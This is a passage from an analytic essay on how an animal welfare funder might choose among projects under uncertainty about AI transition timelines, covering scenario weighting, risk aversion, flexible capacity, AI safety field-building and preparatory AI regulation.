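The funder turned to these rules because the board could not agree on probabilities, but choosing scenarios can amount to choosing probabilities. Averaging the three scenarios with equal weights gives "no transition for decades" a one-third chance. If the analyst divides each kind of early transition into five versions, perhaps by year, there are eleven scenarios and that chance falls to one in eleven. The fast reform then averages 1,082 units and the slow programme 1,073, which reverses their order without any new evidence.

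Counting acceptable scenarios can have the same effect. Mogensen and Thorstad cite Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta, three operations researchers who noted in 1972 that their own robustness measure was equivalent to treating all outcomes as equally likely and valuing acceptable ones at 1 and all others at 0. To read the fall from 120 expensive cases to 25 as a reduction in risk, the water agency had to assume that the cases deserved roughly equal weight.

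That objection does not apply to the funder's satisficing result at 500 units. The fast reform passes in every scenario, so it would come first however the analyst divided or weighted them. Leaving out a scenario is different, because it amounts to giving that scenario zero probability. Without the first row of the table, the largest regrets are 940 for the fast reform, 1,640 for the slow programme and 700 for the team, so minimax regret favours the team.

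Such an omission can reverse a conclusion, as it did when the US Congress was deciding in 2007 whether to renew federal support for terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that the programme would cost taxpayers money, assuming that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. Lempert and colleagues varied that payment from nothing to the full loss and found that the programme would save taxpayers money at almost any figure above zero.

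Robust satisficing has the same problem when it is applied to sets of probabilities instead of scenarios. If the funder counts every way of dividing probability among the scenarios equally, the fast reform has an expected value of at least 1,000 units in 86% of them and the slow programme in 84%. A slightly different way of counting would reverse that order. Savage's more basic objection is that a funder who attaches weights to different sets of probabilities can average them into a single set. Equal weights give each scenario a probability of one third, and the funder could then simply calculate expected values and choose the slow programme.

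Mogensen and Thorstad suggest the reply that weights are probabilities only if exactly one of the things weighted is true. On one view, no single set of probabilities is correct, and the whole range is the right response to poor evidence. The weights then measure how much of the range supports an option, and nothing justifies averaging them. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how many people this will persuade, and they think the charge is harder to avoid when an analyst counts scenarios, since exactly one scenario will happen.

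### The probability at which the choice changes

The funder can make its assumptions explicit by asking what it would have to believe to choose each option. Let a be the chance of no transition for decades. The slow programme has a higher expected value than the fast reform if

11,800a > 4,900a + 700(1 − a)

This holds when a is above about 9%. When a is above about 14%, the slow programme also beats the flexible team, however likely it is that a transition would leave room to act. The board doesn't have to agree on a number, because a member who puts the chance at 20% and one who puts it at 60% can both support the slow programme.

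They do have to agree on whether the transition never comes, as the figures of 4,900 and 11,800 assume, or comes late. If it comes after 30 years, the fast reform yields about 2,160 units and the slow programme about 3,570, and the chance needed to justify the slow programme rises from 9% to 33%. Dickens's 15% chance of no AGI by 2050 would therefore justify the slow programme if "no AGI by 2050" means the transition never comes, but not if it means the transition comes after 30 years.

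The funder can also use the fourth step of Robust Decision Making and revise the option that fails. It could review the slow programme after three years, when three-quarters of the budget remains, and move that money into the fast reform if a transition looks close. In an early transition, this would produce 75 units a year for the remaining four years, or 300 units instead of none. With the original figures, the required chance of no transition then falls from 9% to about 5.5%. This assumes that the warning is reliable, since a false alarm would lose most of the 11,800 units.

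### Difference-making risk aversion

Even if the board accepts these expected values, difference-making risk aversion may put some members off a project that has an 80% chance of achieving nothing.

We can model this attitude by taking the square root of the units an option adds before averaging over the scenarios. The first few hundred units then count for more than the same number added to a large success. With a 20% chance of no transition, the fast reform scores about 35 and the slow programme about 22, although the slow programme has the higher expected value (2,360 compared with 1,540). The slow programme scores higher only if the chance of no transition is above about 41%, compared with 9% before. This kind of risk aversion favours quick projects because they are more likely to produce something before a transition can stop them.

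Ordinary risk aversion about animal welfare would have much less effect. Suppose all hens together have ten million units of welfare in every scenario before the funder adds anything. If we instead take the square root of total welfare, adding 700 or 11,800 units changes the total so little that the ranking is almost the same as under expected value. The hens gain nothing from the funder's confidence that it was the one who helped them. A charity may still have practical reasons to want visible results, such as keeping its donors and staff.

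When many funders share this attitude, they can all end up with less. For example, suppose each of 100 funders can choose either a certain 100 units or a 20% chance of 1,000. If everyone takes the certain option, the total is 10,000. If everyone takes the gamble on separate projects, the expected total is 20,000, and the chance of ending up below 10,000 is about 0.2%.

That comparison depends on the projects failing independently. A hundred slow programmes would all fail in the same early transition, so spreading money among them gives little protection. To reduce that risk, the funders need some projects that do well in an early transition.

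### Dividing the money

If an option's value rises in proportion to the money spent on it, splitting a budget can't produce a higher expected value than putting everything into the best option. A funder may still split its budget to secure a minimum value. Putting five-sevenths into the fast reform and two-sevenths into the slow programme produces 500 units in either kind of early transition and about 6,870 if there is no transition. This split passes the 500-unit test in all three scenarios. The fast reform alone also passes, but it produces about 2,000 fewer units than the split if there is no transition.

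A community of funders has a further reason to divide its money, because the best opportunities in any one line of work run out. Suppose ten funders have one budget each, the chance of no transition is 20%, and the two kinds of early transition are equally likely. The first budget spent on the slow programme is worth 2,360 units, on the fast reform 1,540 and on a flexible team 1,056. If each further budget for the same option is worth 20% less than the one before, the best division is five budgets for slow programmes, three for fast reforms and two for flexible teams.

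On these figures, a funder acting alone would choose the slow programme. But if the other nine funders have already paid for five slow programmes, two fast reforms and two teams, the tenth does the most good by funding another fast reform, which is worth 986 units, compared with 773 for a sixth slow programme. The tenth funder's choice therefore depends on what the others have left unfunded as well as on its own forecast.

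Ord similarly distinguishes what one person should do about AI from what a community should do. He recommends that governments, academics and civil society give early transformative AI somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. Work on safety and governance is also likely to be more neglected now than later, which makes early work more valuable.

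But he suspects that people who already specialise in AI risk are neglecting projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field or training students. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real effect. Since he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, a book keeps about 80% of the expected value it would otherwise have. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be their best option about half the time after they allow for AI.

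That guess applies to people whose best option is often several times better than their second best, and to waits shorter than the slow programme's.

Ord is unsure whether the specialists have gone beyond hedging to betting on an early date, because it is hard to know everything they are working on. A small funder has the same difficulty in its own field, but it can ask the largest donors what they plan to fund before it chooses.

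## Building flexible capacity and deciding when to use it

A funder who chooses the flexible team still has to decide which kinds of capacity to buy, because some are much easier to redirect than others. The funder also has to decide when the team should stop waiting and spend its reserve, which helps no animals until then.

### What makes capacity flexible

Capacity is flexible if its holders are able and permitted to use it for a new purpose. If donors give a charity a million dollars for cage-free campaigns, the charity is well funded, but the money is not flexible because spending it on anything else would require the donors' consent. The table lists six forms of capacity and one way a transition could spoil each.

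| Form | What it allows | How a transition could spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted reserves | Paying for a project nobody had planned | Money or property rights lose their force |
| Staff with general skills | Moving from company negotiations to law or research | AI does the same work better |
| Research on strategy | Recognising a good project sooner | The researchers assumed the wrong kind of world |
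| Relationships | Reaching whoever makes a decision | Somebody else now makes it |
| Familiarity with AI tools | Doing more with the same staff | Opponents have the same tools |
| Authority to change plans | Acting without months of approval | Managers use the authority for other aims |

Vaintrob and West's similar list for animal advocates includes strategy work, preparation for research done by AI, contacts in the AI world, and perhaps promises of computing power alongside money and staff. They would also protect what the field already has, such as its reputation and the goodwill of people who work on AI.

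They advise against building a mass movement around AI and animals. Such a movement is hard to redirect because people join it for its message. If its leaders learn that they have been making the wrong demand, they can redirect its money in a day, but many supporters may keep making the old demand.

### DiGiovanni's objection to building capacity

DiGiovanni thinks capacity-building doesn't escape cluelessness. He distinguishes high-footprint capacity, which changes a lot in the world as people build it, from low-footprint capacity, which changes less.

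High-footprint work includes building movements, spreading values and gaining influence over how companies and governments develop AI. Its defenders argue that, however events unfold, the future will go better by their own standards if people who share their values hold more power. DiGiovanni replies that "power" covers many things, including access to advanced AI, influence over governments and armies, bargaining leverage and protection from catastrophe. Gaining one may mean losing another. For example, helping the United States win a race to build AI might strengthen liberal democratic values but also make a misaligned AI more likely. A movement that warns about powerful AI can also attract people who want to build it.

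Low-footprint work includes saving money, selectively contacting influential people with very similar priorities, and doing research that one shares only selectively. DiGiovanni accepts that this could well help our successors find projects they judge to be good, but he argues that we have to judge it from our present position and include its side effects. Someone who saves money may inspire others to save too, and those people may then fail to fund something urgent that would have done a lot of good. He admits that raising such effects looks like nitpicking, but he thinks it looks that way only because we give too much weight to the consequences we intend.

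DiGiovanni argues against relying on better-equipped successors to repair any damage, because some of it will be irreversible by the time they understand it, and because the capacity may end up with people who have other values.

Suppose the flexible team's intended work is worth 820 units, and its side effects could add or subtract up to 1,000. The total then lies between −180 and 1,820, so the maximality rule does not rank the team against doing nothing. Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, would say the team is better to degree 0.82, which is 820 divided by 1,000. If the side effects could be ten times as large, the degree would fall to about 0.08.

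DiGiovanni doubts that we can know even the sign of such a degree. If the side effects range from −10,000 to +8,000 instead of being symmetric, the midpoint of the total is −180, and the team is slightly worse than doing nothing. Nobody could justify choosing either range over the other.

Vinding agrees that capacity-building probably has large side effects and is not robust in DiGiovanni's sense, but argues that some comparisons are still possible. He points out that past discoveries have more often reversed the case for particular large-scale projects than the case for saving and research. He also argues that unawareness favours capacity, because people with money and skills can act on considerations that nobody has thought of yet. DiGiovanni replies that the ability to act on new considerations doesn't help if the side effects outweigh everything the capacity achieves.

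The record of past discoveries is weak evidence for Vinding's view, since people have probably looked much harder for objections to large projects than to savings accounts. His second argument is better, but it holds only if side effects are limited in size. The team's ability to learn matters a great deal when side effects can reach 1,000 units, but hardly matters when they can reach 10,000.

### Can we be clueless about learning?

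The reply many people find most natural is that DiGiovanni's conclusion proves too much. *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* argues that it is implausible to be clueless even about learning. If we could in principle learn that some strategies are better than others, steps towards that knowledge should at least sometimes be better than acting at random. Staying alive, resting when tired and studying the question help people achieve almost any goal, and it is unclear why impartial altruism should be an exception.

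The same reply has caveats. Learning takes time and money, and new information can widen a range of probabilities, an effect called *dilation*. Suppose the funder puts the chance that the fast reform has good long-run effects between 0.40 and 0.60. Someone then tosses a fair coin out of sight, so the chance of heads is exactly 0.5. An oracle truthfully reports that the coin landed heads if the reform is good and tails if it is bad. The chance of heads now equals the chance that the reform is good, so it has widened to between 0.40 and 0.60. Some people with imprecise probabilities would even have to pay to avoid free information.

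Impartial altruism may be different because it requires counting every effect on everyone. A runner who studies training methods can ignore what an hour of reading does to strangers, because those effects have nothing to do with running faster. For an impartial altruist, learning may reliably improve knowledge while its other effects remain impossible to evaluate. The reply makes DiGiovanni's conclusion harder to believe, but it does not show where his argument goes wrong.

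Clifton objected to Vinding's degrees of preference, but Aldred reports that the essay prompted Clifton to consider looking for cases where such a rule does give a verdict. DiGiovanni allows that someone could accept the first two premises of his unawareness argument and still think saving resources is justified. That person should then save and give up popular projects that depend on arbitrary judgements about unknown effects.

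His objection applies equally to all three options, so it gives the funder no reason to prefer the other two to the team. But if the funder responds by bracketing everything after the transition, the fast reform keeps its 739 units, while the team loses most of its value because most of what it might do comes later. A funder who wants to pay for the team therefore has to reject the objection rather than bracket the unknown effects.

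### AI safety: recruiting people before choosing projects

The largest programme of this kind is the effort to bring more people into AI safety. Asya Bergal describes it from a funder's perspective in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. The team she works on at Coefficient Giving gave more than $150 million in 2025 to research training, university groups, career advice, workshops and similar projects.

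Her basic argument is that someone who spends a little time persuading an equally talented friend to enter the field for life almost doubles their lifetime impact. The argument depends on how good the person's own work would have been and on how easily people change careers. If nobody knows whether the field's work is good on balance, doubling the number of people who do it doubles the possible harm as well as the possible benefit, without showing which is larger.

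Bergal's evidence is mostly about how easily careers change. In 2020 and 2023, her team surveyed a few hundred people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. The team asked them to name, without prompting, the four most important influences on their careers. In 2023, 60% named a programme or organisation that the team was funding. University groups came up in 25% of answers, the career advisers 80,000 Hours in 20%, and a series of conferences in 12%.

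These are large shares for an unprompted question, but they do not show how many people would have stayed out of the field without the programmes. Julian Hazell, who makes grants at Coefficient Giving, says he would probably have entered AI governance anyway, though a grant and a fellowship made him useful much sooner. Suppose 60 in 100 people name a programme, and a third of those 60 would otherwise have done something else. The programmes then added 20 people to the field and helped the other 40 contribute sooner.

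The survey also covered people in or close to the field, so it could not count those whom a programme had put off, and the funder was studying its own grants. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites a Coefficient Giving survey with much the same result as evidence that the field would have grown far less without active recruitment. This support is not independent, because 80,000 Hours is one of the programmes that respondents named.

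Readers of Bergal's post argued about whether there is still time for recruits to become useful. One, who expects AI to match the best experts by 2028, guessed that about half of those who start within a year will never catch up with AI systems at research. Bergal answered that many people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of becoming involved. She thinks that short timelines somewhat weaken the case for work with much younger people, such as high school students, but that most other capacity-building still looks very good. Another reader thought that little of the field's impact comes from research anyway, and that more comes from helping people understand the situation.

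### Did the programme speed up AI?

A more serious objection is that this recruitment has already done net harm. One commenter argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, loosely speaking, resulted from earlier efforts to build capacity against existential risk. If those companies brought dangerous AI closer, the harm could outweigh everything else the recruits achieved.

Bergal replies that anyone who blames capacity-building for the companies must also credit it with the whole movement concerned about catastrophic risk. She thinks that without the companies or the movement, the world would have gained little time and faced the danger with less understanding. She also expects new recruits to speed up AI much less than the early ones may have done, because so many other people and so much other money have since entered the industry. Another commenter, Habryka, agrees that the benefits should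 be counted just as broadly but finds net harm quite plausible. He thinks some capacity-building is very good and some very bad. His rough test is whether it puts people in positions that give them incentives to build more powerful AI and gain power themselves, or to help others form accurate beliefs.

A defender of MATS, a training programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, gave a hypothetical example. If 10,000 people work on making AI more capable and 1,000 on safety, and MATS adds 500 to each side, the ratio improves from 10:1 to 7:1. Actual alumni appear to favour safety more than this even split assumes. One reading of the alumni data, which leaves out independent researchers, gives 100 people in safety for every 3 in capabilities. Someone from MATS cited longer-term data with a less favourable ratio of 8 in safety for every 1 in capabilities.

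With eight safety recruits for every capabilities recruit, the programme does more good than harm unless a typical capabilities recruit does over eight times as much harm as a typical safety recruit does good. The commenter from MATS thinks one new safety researcher makes up for perhaps 100 in capabilities.

But these ratios cannot refute the charge about the companies, because someone who founds an AI company counts as one person in the data and may change the pace of AI more than a thousand employees do. Relying on these counts also means assuming that safety research makes the world safer. One commenter worried that making today's systems more reliable also helps companies deploy stronger ones, for which the same methods may fail.

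Nobody can say with much confidence whether the programme has done good overall, because that depends on how AI would have developed without it. It is a clear case of high-footprint capacity, since its founders meant to prepare for AI and may have sped up its development. The funder's team would pose much less risk of this kind by saving money and studying farm policy than by recruiting hundreds of people into AI companies to promote animal welfare.

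### Radical optionality: preparing to regulate

Governments face a choice like the funder's. If they regulate AI now, they may write bad rules that are hard to change, but if they wait until the dangers are clear, they may lack the staff, information or legal powers to act. Winter and Bullock propose in *Radical Optionality* that governments build the ability to regulate before they decide whether to regulate.

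Their case rests on five assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within about ten years.
2. Its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, especially under sensible governance.
3. Nobody knows how or when it will arrive, or how best to govern it.
4. It will eventually need some governance because it has both civilian and military uses.
5. Institutions take so long to build that a government which waits for certainty may be too late.

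The argument depends mostly on the fifth assumption. If a government could hire experts and pass laws in a month, it would lose little by waiting.

The proposed measures are meant to give governments better information and faster powers. AI companies would report on their most advanced systems, and employees could disclose dangers to the right government office without fear of retaliation. Close allies would share what they learn. Regulators could update legal definitions faster than a legislature can amend a statute, and governments would learn to test new models before release. There would also be voluntary security standards to prevent model theft.

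Winter and Bullock say that the measures would place only negligible burdens on companies and that taxpayers would bear the main cost. That is plausible for whistleblower protection and for hiring experts, but less so for government testing, which they would allow to be mandatory. A compulsory test can delay a product, and imposing one is already a form of regulation.

They also conclude that almost anything governments can do to improve the odds even slightly is worth doing, because so much is at stake. Like other arguments from huge stakes, this one works only for measures that are more likely to help than to harm. Careless or self-interested regulators can also use a power meant to let careful ones respond quickly, and flexible definitions make misuse easier.

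The proposal is still more specific than a general call for capacity, because each measure has a clear use, such as finding out what a model can do or changing an obsolete definition. The proposal also gives regulators authority in advance, which the funder's team needs too. If a danger leaves 18 months to respond and a new law takes two years, a regulator with excellent information but no powers will be unable to act in time.

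### Do flexible organisations adapt better?

The claim that flexible organisations cope better with surprises is difficult to test. Management researchers use the word *slack* for resources beyond what an organisation needs for its current work. Organisations can use slack to experiment and to change plans suddenly, but they can also use it to continue projects that they would rightly have ended on a tighter budget.

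The pandemic of 2020 forced many charities to change course at once, but comparing those that held unrestricted grants with those whose money was tied to particular programmes would not show whether flexible funding helped them adapt. Donors tend to give unrestricted money to organisations they already trust, so if those charities adapted better, the reason might be the money or the good management that had attracted it. A fair test would need donors to remove restrictions at random, or at least for reasons unrelated to quality. It would also have to measure the results for people or animals, since a charity can change its programmes quickly and make them worse.

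Bergal offers anecdotal evidence about slack. She says that much successful capacity-building began as a side project, including MATS, which full-time Stanford students started. Several of the careers she describes depended on people being free to change plans. Max Nadeau went to the San Francisco Bay Area expecting to stay three days, stayed six weeks to help teach a course, and later took a semester off for an internship. Marius Hobbhahn paused his doctorate to join MATS. There he concluded that nobody was testing AI systems for deception, which he considered the biggest problem, and he founded Apollo Research to do it.

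Hobbhahn's case is close to what the funder hopes for, because he got general training before he chose the project. However, Bergal asked people whose work she already considered valuable. Her examples leave out everyone who paused a degree and found nothing useful to do, so they show that loose commitments can lead to valuable work but not how often they do.

The best quantitative evidence still comes from a model of the Californian water agency's five-yearly reviews, in which the agency always notices a problem and acts on it. Real managers may do neither, so the funder should not assume that a team with a flexible budget will adapt. The team needs rules that require it to look for changes and respond to them.

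### Deciding in advance when to spend

The funder should agree on these rules before the transition looks close. Staff paid from the reserve have a reason to conclude every year that the right moment to use it has not arrived, so someone with no financial interest in the reserve should take part in each review.

The team first needs signs of which future is emerging. To find out whether governments or a few AI companies are making the rules for food producers, it could watch whether legislatures still pass and enforce new farming laws, whether supermarkets have handed their purchasing to AI systems, and whether officials or AI companies settle disputes about food standards.

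One sign alone may mislead. Suppose each of three signs gives a false alarm in 10% of ordinary years and appears in 70% of years with a real change. If the team acts on any one sign, it catches 97% of real changes but has a false alarm in 27% of ordinary years. If it requires two of the three, it catches 78% of real changes and has a false alarm in about 3% of ordinary years. These figures assume that the signs' errors are independent, but a single exaggerated news story could set off all three.

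The right rule depends on whether acting too early or too late would do more harm. A team that can reverse its first steps might release a small part of the budget after one sign and the rest after two.

The team also needs a deadline for deciding, because it could always learn a little more by waiting. Suppose it spends 3% of its original budget each year on salaries and rent. As time passes, it becomes more likely to judge the world correctly but less likely to still be able to act.

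| Year of action | Judges correctly | Can still act | Budget left | Value in units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 80% | 91% | 801 |
| 4 | 80% | 72% | 88% | 811 |
| 5 | 83% | 63% | 85% | 743 |
| 8 | 95% | 40% | 76% | 553 |

On these numbers, the team should act in year 4. If it waits until year 5, it is worth barely more than the 739 units the funder could have had from the fast reform, and if it waits until year 8, much less. The percentages are invented. A real team would revise them at every review, and should then ask whether another year would improve its judgement enough to justify the lost chance to act and the year's costs.

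If the team reaches its deadline without a good project, the money should go to a default use that the funder has already named. The fast reform would be an obvious choice. With 88% of the budget left, it would produce about 650 units if nothing had disrupted it by year 4. At a total hazard of 12%, that fallback is worth only about 402 units today, so an idle reserve loses expected value even if none of the money is wasted.

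Waiting for better tools needs a similar limit. One of Vinding's readers pointed out that a team can sensibly wait for technology that others will develop anyway, but not for technology that depends on somebody doing the work now, while it is still expensive. Vinding added that some chances to build capacity may disappear. A team that postpones hiring, for example, may find that the people it wanted have taken other jobs.

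### Keeping the team able to act

Even a team that recognises the new world may not know how to help in it. Campaigners needed years to learn which companies respond to pressure and which laws officials enforce, and they may have to relearn much of this after the transition. Suppose the team takes two years to find a good project, and its chance of being able to act falls by a fifth each year. A 50% chance then drops to 32%, and the team's value falls from 820 units to about 525, well below that of the fast reform. Planning a project in advance for each expected world would shorten the search, but it would help less in a world nobody had expected.

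Some advocates reply that quick, ordinary projects also build capacity. A campaign that wins a pledge this year gives staff practice, shows allies that the team is competent, and may reach influential people who would ignore a strategy paper.

This practice can involve only a small net loss. If the team spends a tenth of its budget on a small version of the fast reform, it gains about 74 units directly and loses 82 from its later work. Raising the team's chance of judging the new world correctly by half a percentage point would make up the 8-unit difference, and the team could easily learn that much from a year of real campaigning. The comparison assumes that a tenth of the money buys a tenth of the reform, which may be false if a company either signs a pledge or refuses.

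Practice projects can also come to dominate a team's work. A team that becomes good at cage-free campaigns will have staff, donors and a reputation that depend on continuing them, so it will be less flexible than one would expect from its budget. A cap on practice projects' share of spending would help, as would a rule that each project ends unless someone makes a new case for it.

The reviews should check three things besides the signs of a transition:

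- **Aims.** The grant should fix the purpose, such as reducing animal suffering, and leave the method open. An outside trustee can compare each year's spending with that purpose and move the money to another named charity if the team abandons it.
- **Reserves.** The team should report how much it could spend within a month, who would have to approve it, and how much it has spent on itself. Money in an account that takes a year to unlock is no use in a fast transition.
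- **Skills.** Once a year, staff should take one of the expected worlds and prepare a project for it within two weeks, using their real lawyers, bank and contacts. If they cannot do it in ordinary times, they are unlikely to manage it during an upheaval.
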